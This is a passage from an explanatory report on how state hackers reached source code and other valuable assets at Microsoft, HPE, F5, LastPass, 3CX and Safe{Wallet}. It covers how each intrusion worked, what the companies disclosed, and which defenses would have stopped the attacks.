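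Few companies had more people who could have prevented the intrusion. Smith (2024) told Congress in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* that Microsoft tracks more than 300 state hacking groups. In November 2023, the month the hackers got in, the company launched a security program in response to the stolen signing key. Microsoft expanded the program after the Russian intrusion, and by June 2024 the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it.

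However, the case is good evidence that a company can spend heavily on security and still leave an easy way in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which blamed the Chinese intrusion partly on Microsoft's culture, was troubled that the Russian one came only months later. The case is weaker evidence about a company that has closed off its old accounts.

*TRANSCRIPT* (Miller, 2024) records Representative Bennie Thompson saying at a congressional hearing that the hackers had used "unsophisticated tactics" and that basic security tools would have stopped them. Thompson was probably right about how the hackers first got in, since a guessed password is not much use against an account that also requires a code from a phone. But the next stage took skill, because the hackers had to recognize what an obscure test application could do and then use it to get into the company's email.

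Removing the application's access might have been an even better defense than adding a second login factor. The hackers could still have guessed the password, but they would have needed another way into the corporate environment. Microsoft now advises customers to look for privileges held by accounts and applications nobody uses anymore, and to limit each application to the mailboxes it needs.

### How stolen email led to source code

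The hackers still had the email they had copied before losing access to the mailboxes. On March 8, 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the hackers had used information from that email to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems.

Some of the emails contained secrets that Microsoft and its customers had sent each other. *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) reports that these included passwords, certificates and authentication keys. For example, a customer might email a password to a Microsoft engineer who is helping to fix a broken system. Anyone who later reads the message can use the password until the customer changes it.

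Microsoft said the hackers were trying to use several types of secret, but it did not specifically say that they had used one from an email to get into the repositories. The emails could have helped in other ways, such as by showing which employees worked on the code. Microsoft thought the hackers might be using the emails to work out where to attack next.

The hackers also increased some of their other attacks, spraying passwords in February at up to ten times January's already high volume. Smith later told Congress that hackers from this agency used to withdraw once a victim discovered them, but had begun to put more resources into fighting for control of the victim's computers. In March Microsoft warned investors that the attack was continuing and that the hackers might gain further access.

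### What Microsoft has not said about the code

In January, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the hackers had accessed its source code. In a March blog post, it confirmed that they had accessed some source code repositories. In a filing for investors the same day, it said only that the hackers had used stolen information "to gain, or attempt to gain" access to them.

Neither document says which products the code belonged to, how much of it the hackers saw, or whether they copied any of it or could have changed it. A Microsoft spokesman declined to describe the code to Bajak, and the company would not say how many email accounts the hackers had read. After the SolarWinds campaign, by contrast, Microsoft named three products whose code the hackers had downloaded and confirmed that they had not altered any code. It does not appear to have published similar details about this intrusion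 since.

The repositories might have held something as valuable as Microsoft's login code, or only code for minor internal tools. The intrusion is almost the reverse of the signing key case, because Microsoft knows how the hackers got in but the public cannot tell whether they stole a crown jewel.

Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of using misleading statements to hide the truth. Nothing public shows that Microsoft deliberately misled anyone in January, when it described its findings as current and its investigation as unfinished. But the change in its statements between January and March is a good reason not to treat "no evidence" of access as proof that there was none. Microsoft had also reported no evidence of access to its AI systems in January, and in March it neither repeated nor withdrew that statement.

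### The effect on customers and federal agencies

Microsoft said in March that it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. Customers were still at risk, because the hackers could use passwords from stolen emails to log in to customers' accounts.

The hackers used stolen login details at least once, at the Department of Veterans Affairs. They found one set in the stolen email and used it around January 2024 to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024, *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*). The department's press secretary said they were inside "for just one second, presumably to see if the credentials worked" (Perez, 2024, *Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account*). The department found that they had not compromised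 any patient data. It learned of the intrusion in March and changed the exposed login details, along with others across its Microsoft systems.

On April 2, CISA issued an emergency order, *ED 24-02*, to civilian federal agencies. In it, CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen email between these agencies and Microsoft, and called this "a grave and unacceptable risk". Agencies had to deal immediately with any password, token or key the hackers might have. By April 30, they also had to check their login records for signs of misuse and work out what all the stolen correspondence contained. When CISA (2024) made the order public on April 11, it warned that the theft might have affected other organizations too.

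Other victims came forward that summer. The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America, said that the hackers might have stolen some of its data, but nothing sensitive about security or individuals. The Peace Corps said that Microsoft had notified it and that its staff had dealt with the problem. Gorrivan and colleagues report that the hack also exposed more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas.

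More than five months after Microsoft discovered the intrusion, it was still working out whose email the hackers had taken. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024) reported in late June that some customers were only then learning they were affected. Microsoft sent them a link to arrange a review of the stolen messages. Some customers asked on Reddit whether the notice was a phishing attempt, much as Congressman Bacon had distrusted Microsoft's warning the year before.

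CISA closed the emergency order in January 2026, along with nine others listed by HSToday, a homeland security news site. The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog* explains that most of the ten concerned software flaws that CISA now covers in a separate catalog. CISA judged that the other three, including the Microsoft order, had achieved their aims and that changes in practice had made them obsolete. The decision suggests that agencies had dealt with the exposed passwords and keys, but it adds no new information about Microsoft's source code.

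### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and TeamViewer

Midnight Blizzard had broken into another large technology company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), several months earlier. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces HPE's notice to investors. HPE learned on December 12, 2023, that the group was suspected of getting into its cloud email. It concluded that the hackers had been copying data since May 2023 from a small percentage of its mailboxes, including those of security staff.

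HPE told CRN that the email system was Microsoft's Office 365 (*HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack*). But the theft from HPE began about six months before the hackers got into Microsoft's test account, so it cannot have started with a password found in email stolen from Microsoft in that intrusion. HPE's notice does not explain how the hackers got into its email.

HPE had already learned in June 2023 that the hackers had copied a limited number of its SharePoint files. It brought in outside experts and took steps to remove the hackers, but it did not learn about the stolen email for another six months. It now thinks the two thefts are probably related.

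*Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company* (Thomson, 2025), a lawyer's letter to Maryland's attorney general, disclosed that the hackers might also have seen personal information about 33 Maryland residents. HPE began notifying the people affected on January 29, 2025, more than a year after it learned of the email theft. Neither the letter nor the notice to investors mentions stolen source code.

The group broke into the German software company TeamViewer in June 2024. Bloomberg reported that TeamViewer's investigators linked the attack to the login details of a standard employee account.

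## The theft of F5's source code and vulnerability data, disclosed in 2025

In October 2025 the American company F5 disclosed that state hackers had stolen part of the source code for its BIG-IP products, along with information about flaws in them it had not yet made public. F5 named the product and the systems the files came from, whereas Microsoft has not said which code the Russian hackers reached in 2024. F5 has published much less about how the hackers got in.

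### Why a list of unfixed flaws is a crown jewel

BIG-IP products sit between an organization's applications and the people who use them. Their basic function is load balancing, directing incoming traffic to the right servers so that applications run smoothly. They can also act as firewalls and control who may log in. F5's customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025).

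A hacker who takes over a BIG-IP device may be able to read or alter the traffic that passes through it. CISA warned that hackers could also get credentials from F5 products and use them to move deeper into a network. Many BIG-IP devices face the internet because their traffic comes from there. *Threat Brief*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, counted more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. One organization can have many such machines, so the number of networks at risk is smaller.

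Finding a zero-day in a product like this takes skill and often a lot of time. But F5's engineers keep records of the flaws they are working on, and a thief who copies those records gets flaws that the company has already found and its customers can't yet fix. After Aurora, George Kurtz of McAfee considered such records the most valuable thing to steal from a source code system.

The vulnerability records lose much of their value once F5 releases fixes and customers install them. The source code stays useful for longer, because hackers can keep searching it for flaws that F5 has missed. CISA warned in its emergency directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), that the code could give the hackers "a technical advantage".

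### What F5 disclosed

F5 learned of the intrusion on August 9, 2025, according to its October 15 notice to investors. On September 12, the US Department of Justice decided that F5 should delay telling the public. F5 released fixes for BIG-IP on the day it announced the theft, and CISA gave federal agencies a week to update their F5 products.

The hackers had long-term access to two systems that F5 named, the development environment for BIG-IP and an engineering knowledge platform where F5's staff kept technical notes. The hackers copied files from these systems, including portions of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws.

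Some of the files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their F5 products. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), a post by its security chief, Christopher Burger, explains that these were mainly internal notes about troubleshooting, bug fixes and requests for new features. They could save a hacker some work, since they describe a customer's equipment and what has gone wrong with it.

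F5 found no evidence that the hackers had changed its source code or the systems that build and release its software. This mattered most to customers, because a backdoor in BIG-IP could have done what SUNBURST did in Orion. Checking only the stored code would have missed a change like the one at SolarWinds, but F5's statement also covers the build systems. Two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed the evidence and agreed. F5 chose both firms, but their agreement still makes its statement more credible.

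F5 admitted the theft in a legal filing. The stolen files probably included a crown jewel, though F5 hasn't said how much of its source code they contained. The company said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an outsider run code on a device. If that was right, the list of flaws the hackers got was less dangerous than the phrase "undisclosed vulnerabilities" suggests.

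### Who blamed China

F5 attributed the theft to a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor", but neither F5 nor CISA's directive named the state. The claim that it was China comes from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025). The sources said that F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, was personally briefing customers about hackers linked to China, and that F5's representatives had told customers the hackers were inside for at least 12 months. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

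News reports based on unnamed sources rank low on the Congressional Research Service's scale, but these sources were describing what F5 itself had told its customers. One part of their account also has some support. They said F5 had sent customers a guide to finding BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a Chinese group uses, and a week later F5 confirmed that it was offering customers a guide, written by CrowdStrike, for finding "the threat actor" in their own systems. F5's statement did not mention BRICKSTORM or China, and it noted that the guide was not specific to F5.

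A Chinese group therefore probably carried out the theft, but the public case is weaker than the one against Unit 61398.

### How BRICKSTORM hides

Most large companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops and servers. It records what programs do and raises an alarm when one behaves suspiciously. But many appliances, such as firewalls and the devices that handle remote logins, cannot run EDR software. Companies often leave these appliances out of their central logs, and some don't have a complete list of those they own.

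The BRICKSTORM backdoor runs on these appliances. Three weeks before F5's announcement, *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) described how it works, using investigations by Google's Mandiant. The hackers give the backdoor a name that resembles one of the appliance's own programs, and sometimes make it behave like one. It can also relay their traffic, so their requests to internal websites seem to come from the appliance.

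The hackers control the BRICKSTORM backdoor through web addresses, some of them on ordinary commercial cloud services. Mandiant never saw them use the same address against two victims, so a list of addresses from one intrusion would not have helped the next company. After one victim began investigating, the hackers installed a copy of the backdoor set to stay silent until a date months away, presumably so that it would outlast the investigation.

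From the first appliance, the hackers usually moved on to VMware software, which many companies use to run virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). Whoever controls vCenter, the VMware program that manages these machines, can copy any of them.

In at least two cases, the hackers used vCenter to copy important servers, such as the one that stores an organization's password hashes. The original servers probably had security software, but the hackers never switched the copies on, so the software on them never ran. Instead, they opened the copies' files directly, as someone might remove a laptop's hard drive and read it on another computer. According to one set of logs, they deleted the copy 28 minutes after making it.

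### The campaign against technology firms

Mandiant had been responding to BRICKSTORM intrusions since March 2025, mostly at law firms, technology companies, online software providers and companies that handle office work for others. Yoder and colleagues thought the hackers wanted more than these victims' own secrets. Source code from a technology company could help them find zero-days, and a software provider's systems could lead them to its customers, so F5 was an unusually good target for both purposes.

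In several cases the hackers logged in to a company's internal code store with valid credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. At one victim they found a password in a script, and at another they apparently emptied the server where the company kept its passwords. They also installed a program that could capture what administrators typed into vCenter's login page. The hackers at Google and SolarWinds had also used employees' access to reach the code.

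The hackers also read email, sometimes targeting the mailboxes of developers and system administrators. They opened the mailboxes through cloud applications, some of which had the same full_access_as_app role that Midnight Blizzard had used at Microsoft.

Google's researchers attributed the campaign to a group they call UNC5221 and closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. The hackers were mainly active from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. Several other countries keep the same time, so these hours only weakly support a link to China.

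The researchers removed details that would identify the victims, so readers cannot confirm from the report that F5 was one of them. F5 did hire Mandiant to help with its investigation. If Bloomberg's sources are right about BRICKSTORM, the F5 theft was probably part of this campaign or closely connected to it.

### How the hackers got into F5

F5 has not publicly explained how the hackers first got in. The only detailed account comes from people F5 briefed. They told Bloomberg that the hackers broke in during late 2023 through F5's own BIG-IP software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. They also said F5 told customers that its staff had not followed the security guidelines F5 gives customers.

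One of them said that the hackers then moved to F5's VMware systems and did almost nothing for more than a year. Many companies delete their logs after about a year because storing them is expensive, so a patient intruder can wait for the record of the break-in to disappear. Yoder and colleagues ran into the same problem elsewhere with the BRICKSTORM hackers, who went unnoticed for more than a year on average. In many cases, the victim no longer had the logs from when the hackers arrived.

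F5 declined to comment on this account, but it is plausible, because few companies would tell their customers such an embarrassing story if it weren't true. It also fits what F5 has said publicly. Burger admitted that the company's controls were "uneven" and said it had improved how it tracks its equipment and installs updates. F5 also began running CrowdStrike's EDR software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its own network and offered the same software to customers, which would make it harder for intruders to hide on those devices.

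If the account is right, the hackers needed only a device that F5's staff had failed to secure, and did not have to get help from an employee or even trick one. Like Microsoft with its old test account, F5 knew how to prevent this but had not done so everywhere.

### Whether hackers have used the stolen data

On October 22, 2025, F5 said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws in the stolen files, and had not seen any of the files published. By then, the fixed software had been downloaded about 24,000 times.

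In March 2026 F5 learned that attackers could use one of the flaws it had published on October 15, 2025, to run code on a device without logging in. Hackers were already doing so. The flaw is in Access Policy Manager, the part of BIG-IP that controls users' access to applications. F5 had believed that an attacker could use it only to disrupt the system, and had rated it 7.5 out of 10 for severity, according to NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026). F5 raised the rating to 9.8.

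F5 had said that its October updates fixed the high-severity flaws in the stolen information, so this flaw may well have been among them. Beazley Security (2026), which belongs to an insurance company, concluded that hackers appeared to have used the stolen data to develop their attacks. That is possible, since F5's notes and part of its code would have helped them work out sooner what the flaw could do. But hackers without the stolen data also had about five months to compare the software before and after the October fix and see what F5 had changed.

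The date of the first attack would help decide between these explanations. An attack before October 15, 2025, would suggest that the attackers used the stolen files, because F5 had not yet disclosed the flaw to anyone outside the company. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that F5 did not say when the attacks began. The attackers also interfered with the tool BIG-IP uses to check its files for tampering, which makes it harder for customers to tell whether they were victims.

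The October fix stops the attack, so customers who installed it promptly may have been safe. Many evidently did not. In April 2026, ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* reported that more than 14,000 systems were still exposed to attack through this flaw. A stolen list of flaws can therefore stay useful for months after the company has fixed them all.

Hackers exploited another critical flaw in Access Policy Manager in September 2026, this time before F5 had a fix. The flaw affects devices that issue OAuth tokens to applications. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) lists some affected versions that F5 was already selling before it disclosed the theft, so hackers could have found the flaw in the stolen code. But neither F5 nor CISA identified the attackers in their public records of the flaw, and hackers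 also find zero-days without seeing a product's source code.

### Later source code thefts at Meta and SAP

Source code thefts from large technology companies continued in 2026. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October that hackers had used stolen credentials to get into some of Meta's repositories on GitHub, a service that stores source code. The hackers took code and the personal data of about 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States.

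The method resembles the BRICKSTORM hackers' use of valid credentials to download code, but that is not enough to blame a state. Criminals also steal and sell credentials, and they can use employees' personal data for fraud or extortion. The Meta theft and the November 2026 theft of source code from SAP, a German maker of business software, are each evidence about state hackers only if investigators attribute them to a state.

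## Attacks through engineers' home and personal devices

The hackers at Google, SolarWinds and several of the BRICKSTORM victims reached source code by using access that belonged to employees. Hackers can get that access from an engineer's own computer, especially one at home, where the employer can't monitor it. They used employees' home or personal computers to break into the password manager LastPass in 2022 and 3CX, a maker of business phone software, in an attack discovered in 2023. In 2025 North Korean hackers took over the laptop of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which led to the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. None of the employees appears to have knowingly helped, so they count as deceived employees rather than willing insiders.

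### Why hackers want an engineer's own computer

A company can monitor the laptops it owns, choose which programs run on them and install updates. It can rarely do this on an engineer's home computer, which may run a media player, games and programs downloaded by family members. But if the engineer uses that computer for work, even occasionally, it may hold the same passwords and login tokens as an office laptop.

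Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined LastPass £1.2 million, partly for ignoring the risk of staff accessing company data on personal devices. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) cites National Cyber Security Centre guidance that employers cannot have any confidence in how these devices are set up when staff open company data in a browser. A hacker who takes over such a device may easily get the data, along with saved passwords and login tokens.

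Engineers' computers can be especially useful to hackers because the history of commands typed on them often includes server names and sometimes passwords. FLATROOF, a backdoor for Apple computers that North Korean hackers used in 2026, can copy this history, data from four web browsers, and the file where the computer stores passwords (The Hacker News, *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach*, 2026). Another North Korean group used seven kinds of malware against one financial technology company, including new malware designed to capture data from the victim's computer (Inman and Hernandez, *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, 2026).

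### How a stolen session gets past a second login factor

Multifactor authentication usually protects only the login itself. Hackers who copy a login token afterward, as in the invented example of Ana's laptop, don't need the password or the code.

A session token works only until it expires or the service cancels it. Many services also offer to remember a device with a trusted-device cookie, a small piece of data in the browser that shows the device has passed the second login check. The user then needs only a password next time. A hacker who has both the cookie and the password can start new sessions without a code. The LastPass hackers used a trusted-device cookie, and the Safe{Wallet} hackers used session tokens.

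### How a home computer exposed LastPass's backups

LastPass keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault, which only the customer's master password can open. In 2022 it stored backups of these vaults in Amazon's cloud. To download a readable copy of the backup database, a thief needed three secrets:

- an access key for the Amazon storage;
- the storage key that encrypted the database, which LastPass kept in its source code in encrypted form;
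- a decryption key for that storage key, which LastPass kept in the work vaults of just four senior engineers.

The hackers got the encrypted storage key first. They took over a software developer's company-owned MacBook, used the developer's login to get into the development environment, and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. LastPass never learned how the hackers got into the MacBook, because they had covered their tracks and a scheduled system upgrade had happened at the same time. On August 11, 2022, an attempt to run unauthorized commands from the developer's account set off an alert, and LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day.

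That same day, hackers broke into the home desktop computer of one of the four senior engineers, who lived in the United States. The engineer streamed media with a program called Plex, and the installed copy had a serious flaw known since 2020. The hackers used it to install a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password. They got past the second authentication factor with a stolen trusted-device cookie.

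LastPass had encouraged its staff to link their personal and work vaults, so the same master password opened both. The work vault contained the two secrets the hackers still needed. LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18, but the hackers copied the contents of the engineer's vault on August 20. LastPass had not replaced the storage key because it believed the decryption key was safe with the four engineers.

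By September 22 the hackers had copied the backup database, which included the email addresses of 1.6 million British customers and the vaults of 1.2 million of them. The passwords in the vaults were encrypted, but the website addresses stored with them were not. The ICO (2025) found no evidence that the hackers had decrypted any passwords, but the hackers can keep trying to guess weak master passwords for as long as they have the copy. The vaults are probably the closest thing LastPass has to a crown jewel, since it doesn't store the master passwords that would open them.

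According to a LastPass update that Computer Weekly quoted, the hackers targeted the engineer because of the security controls on the company's own data centers. Employees could reach the internal network remotely only with a company laptop, a VPN and a second factor, but they could open their work vaults from personal devices. That gap mattered more than the flaw in Plex, because any malware on the engineer's computer could have had the same effect.

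The case is weaker evidence about state hackers than about the risk from home computers. LastPass (2023) said it did not know who the attacker was or what they wanted. It said that information from the first intrusion helped the attacker find targets for the second, but the ICO notes that different hackers might have carried out the two. The ICO described the attack as sophisticated and highly targeted, but many criminals, as well as governments, can exploit an old software flaw, install a keylogger and use a stolen cookie.

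### How trading software led hackers into 3CX

The attack on 3CX began at another company, Trading Technologies, which made X_TRADER, a program for professional traders. North Korean hackers put a backdoor into the program's installer, which carried the company's genuine digital signature. Trading Technologies had retired X_TRADER in April 2020, but the infected version was on its website from November 2021 until August 2022. The company counted 97 people who had downloaded it, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*.

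One of them was a 3CX employee, who installed it on a personal computer in 2022. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* says that the backdoor gave the hackers full control of the computer, and that they probably used it to steal the employee's company login details. Two days after taking over the computer, they used those details to enter 3CX's network through its VPN.

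Nobody has explained why the employee wanted X_TRADER. Trading Technologies said that nobody at 3CX had a logical reason to download it and that the two companies had no business relationship. The hackers may therefore have reached 3CX by luck. The group that took over the Affirmed Networks engineer's device may also have reached Microsoft by luck, when Microsoft bought Affirmed.

The stolen login gave the hackers administrator-level access to 3CX's systems, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. They collected more passwords, moved between machines and took over the servers that built the Windows and Mac versions of 3CX's desktop app. In March 2023, customers began downloading versions of the app that contained a backdoor. More than 600,000 organizations used 3CX's software, though the hackers had infected only some versions.

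Security companies noticed the malware on customers' computers within weeks. By then the hackers had begun choosing victims for further attacks, including cryptocurrency companies and, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, targets in the defense industry. Mandiant attributed the attack to a group that it linked, with high confidence, to North Korea.

The 3CX breach is good evidence that state hackers can go from an employee's personal computer to a crown jewel. The hackers controlled the build system well enough to change the product, as at SolarWinds, but in this case investigators know how they got in. The first control to fail was the VPN, which let in someone with a stolen login. 3CX doesn't say whether the VPN required a second factor, and the VPN apparently accepted connections from computers that didn't belong to the company. A second weakness was how much access one employee's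 login gave.

### How a developer's laptop led to the Bybit theft

Safe{Wallet} provides software that lets several people jointly control a cryptocurrency wallet. On February 4, 2025, hackers took over the Mac laptop of one of its developers, who had downloaded what looked like a stock investment simulator. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that the hackers had probably tricked the developer into downloading it. It quotes Safe describing the developer as "one of the very few personnel that had higher access". Safe calls the machine "a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop", which doesn't establish who owned it.

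The developer used the laptop to manage Safe's systems in Amazon's cloud. On February 5 the hackers used the developer's active session tokens to get into those systems, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. They also tried and failed to register their own device to produce login codes for the account. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* explains that Safe required a second factor every 12 hours, so the hackers had to keep taking new tokens and work during the developer's hours.

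The attackers' requests came through a commercial VPN and appeared to come from Kali Linux, an operating system built for security testing. Both would have been unusual if the developer normally worked from a Mac without that VPN, but Safe evidently didn't stop the sessions.

By February 19 the hackers had put malicious code on Safe's website. The security company Distrust attributes the attack mainly to the compromised computer and the hackers' ability to change the website's code directly in Amazon's storage. That direct access made the developer's account extremely valuable. Control of the website was a crown jewel for Safe, much as the build system was for SolarWinds.

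On February 21 Bybit's staff used Safe's website for what they thought was a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which is supposed to be safer because its keys are kept offline. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve each transfer. They all saw the correct details on the website, but the hackers' code changed what they were signing. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the staff approved a change to the wallet's software that gave the hackers control of the wallet.

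Bybit's signers had a chance to catch this because they used hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key and have their own screen. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, said he hadn't checked the transaction on that screen, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. But checking might not have been enough. Trail of Bits partly blames "blind signing", in which people approve a transaction without being able to read what it will do.

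Safe, which hired Mandiant to investigate, attributed the attack to a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor or Jade Sleet. The hackers had deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, so some details about how they got in are uncertain.

### The fake job interviews of 2026

Jade Sleet has kept using developers to break into companies. In September 2026, the security company SentinelOne disclosed that the group had broken into a small IT services provider in India through an engineer's MacBook. The engineer worked in DevOps, which involves running the systems that build and deploy software. The Hacker News reports that the group's campaign uses fake job interviews to target employees of the companies it wants to enter.

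The hackers pose as an employer and give the applicant a coding exercise. It looks like a normal project for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, but one of its files makes Terraform download components from a site the hackers control. The applicant only has to run the usual command to start the project. The hackers then install FLATROOF and a second backdoor, ROOFDECK, which can help them move to other machines.

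The attackers had used the same two backdoors against the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO earlier in 2026. SentinelOne says the Indian company had no ties to cryptocurrency, which suggests that technology companies outside that industry should worry about the method too. A fake interview is also a clever lure because an engineer who becomes suspicious may not want to tell the security team about applying for another job.

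It isn't clear whether the engineer or the company owned the MacBook. If it was a company computer, a ban on personal devices would not have prevented the attack.

### Which defenses would have stopped the attacks

None of the four defenses below would have reliably stopped all three of the better-documented attacks. The LastPass column covers the break-in through the home computer, not the earlier one through the company MacBook.

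| Defense | LastPass | 3CX | Safe{Wallet} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-managed devices only | Probably | Probably, if the VPN checked devices | Not if Safe already managed the laptop |
| Hardware login keys | Not with the trusted-device cookie | Possibly | No |
| Sessions tied to one machine | Only a partial obstacle | No | Only a partial obstacle |
| Approval by two people | Probably, for access to the backups | Not for code changes alone | Probably, for website changes |

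Limiting work to company-managed devices would probably have helped LastPass most. A managed computer would have been unlikely to run an old copy of Plex, and the hackers could not have opened the engineer's work vault from an unapproved machine. LastPass would have had to block other devices, since a written policy alone would not stop someone with a stolen password. The ICO concluded that such a restriction would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, because the first intrusion had begun on a company MacBook.

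A VPN that accepted only managed computers would also have made the stolen 3CX login much less useful, because the hackers would have had to take over a company computer as well. At Safe, the same rule would have helped only if the laptop was the developer's own, and even then the developer might have run the program on a company machine.

Companies can also restrict what managed computers run. The FBI (2024) advises companies with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency to block any downloads and programs that are not on an approved list. Such a list might have stopped the fake investment program at Safe, but it is hard to apply to developers, who constantly download and run new code. It also might not have stopped the fake-interview attack, which used Terraform, a legitimate tool that many companies would approve.

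Hardware login keys are good at stopping phishing, but the LastPass hackers had a cookie that let them skip the second check, and it would have done so even if that check had been a hardware key. If LastPass had required the key at every login, the stolen password would not have worked on the hackers' own computers. But they still controlled the engineer's computer and could have waited for the engineer to open the vault there.

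A hardware key might have helped 3CX more if its VPN had required only a password. But a commentator in a newsletter from the training organization SANS wrote that the employee had apparently connected to 3CX from the personal computer. If so, the hackers could have waited for the employee to log in with the key and then used that connection. At Safe, the hackers stole sessions that had already passed the second-factor check, so the kind of second factor made no difference.

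Tying sessions to one machine addresses that problem more directly. The computer holds a secret that malware cannot easily copy, and must prove it has the secret when it uses the token. With this protection, the hackers who attacked Safe could not have used the developer's tokens on their own computers. They might have sent their commands through the infected laptop instead, but any security software Safe had on the laptop would then have had more opportunity to detect them.

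The same protection would have stopped the hackers from using LastPass's trusted-device cookie on another computer, but not on the engineer's own. It would not have helped 3CX, where the hackers started a new session with a stolen login.

LastPass's backups would have been safer if the storage system had required a second engineer to approve each download. Four engineers had the decryption key, but any one of them could use it alone, so the hackers needed to compromise only one. With the approval rule, they would also have had to deceive a second engineer or take over another account. Safe could likewise have required a second developer to approve any change to its live website, including changes made by editing the files directly in Amazon's storage.

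Bybit required at least three approvals, and the hackers defeated all of them by changing the website that every signer used. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if hackers can deceive the signers. Signers need a way to check the transaction that doesn't depend on that website, such as a hardware wallet that clearly shows what they are about to sign.

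The hackers inserted the 3CX backdoor on the company's build servers, so having a second engineer review code changes would probably not have stopped it. 3CX would have needed to control access to those servers or check the finished app against a separate build. After the attack, 3CX said it was rebuilding its network, starting with an isolated build environment, and looking for tools to ensure that nobody modified its software.

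## Whether isolated production systems held

An isolated environment, like the one 3CX planned for building its software, can be anything from a server with its own password to a computer with no network connection. Several of the companies in these cases said that hackers got into their office systems but not into production. The strength of that evidence depends on what separated the two and how hard the hackers tried to get from one to the other. RSA, TeamViewer and Cloudflare are further cases to compare.

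### Degrees of isolation

The weakest form of isolation is a separate account. An administrator uses one login for email and another for the live servers, so a hacker who steals the email password can't use it on the servers. But if the administrator types both passwords on the same laptop, a hacker who controls the laptop can collect both.

A company can also put its live servers on a separate network and block traffic from office computers, apart from a few permitted routes. It needs those routes so that engineers can install new versions of the software and monitoring programs can collect data from the servers. SolarWinds' Orion was a monitoring program, which is one reason a backdoor in it was so useful to attackers.

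Stricter companies control what can travel along the permitted routes. Some use a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A power station could use one to send readings to its head office without letting anyone there send commands back. Other companies require a second person to approve each transfer. But permitted data may still contain something nobody meant to let through. SolarWinds' customers approved an update that contained a backdoor. Microsoft thought for a time that its signing key had left an isolated environment inside a crash dump.

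The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, meaning the computer has no network connection. The Internal Revenue Service's copy of Orion was harmless because it was offline. But people still have to carry data in and out, for example on a USB drive, and they can carry something they shouldn't. Offline keys did not protect Bybit either, because the hackers tricked its staff into using them.

How far a company can isolate an asset depends on how often the company needs it. A backup that staff need twice a year can stay in a safe, but a login service has to sign tokens all day, so its signing key has to be available to machines that customers can reach.

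### RSA's SecurID seeds

In 2011, hackers stole secret values called seeds from the security company RSA, which might have been able to keep them offline. RSA's main product, SecurID, was a key fob that displayed a changing number. Each fob contained a seed, and the customer's login server had a copy. Both used the seed to produce the same numbers, so an employee who typed in the current number proved that they had the fob. Anyone who stole the seed could produce the numbers without the fob. The thief might still need a PIN, which users normally entered along with the number, as Bellovin (2011) explains in *The RSA SecurID Problem*.

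The SecurID seeds were a crown jewel. Sam Curry, RSA's chief technology officer at the time, told Cybereason's podcast Malicious Life that SecurID made up a little over half of the company's business.

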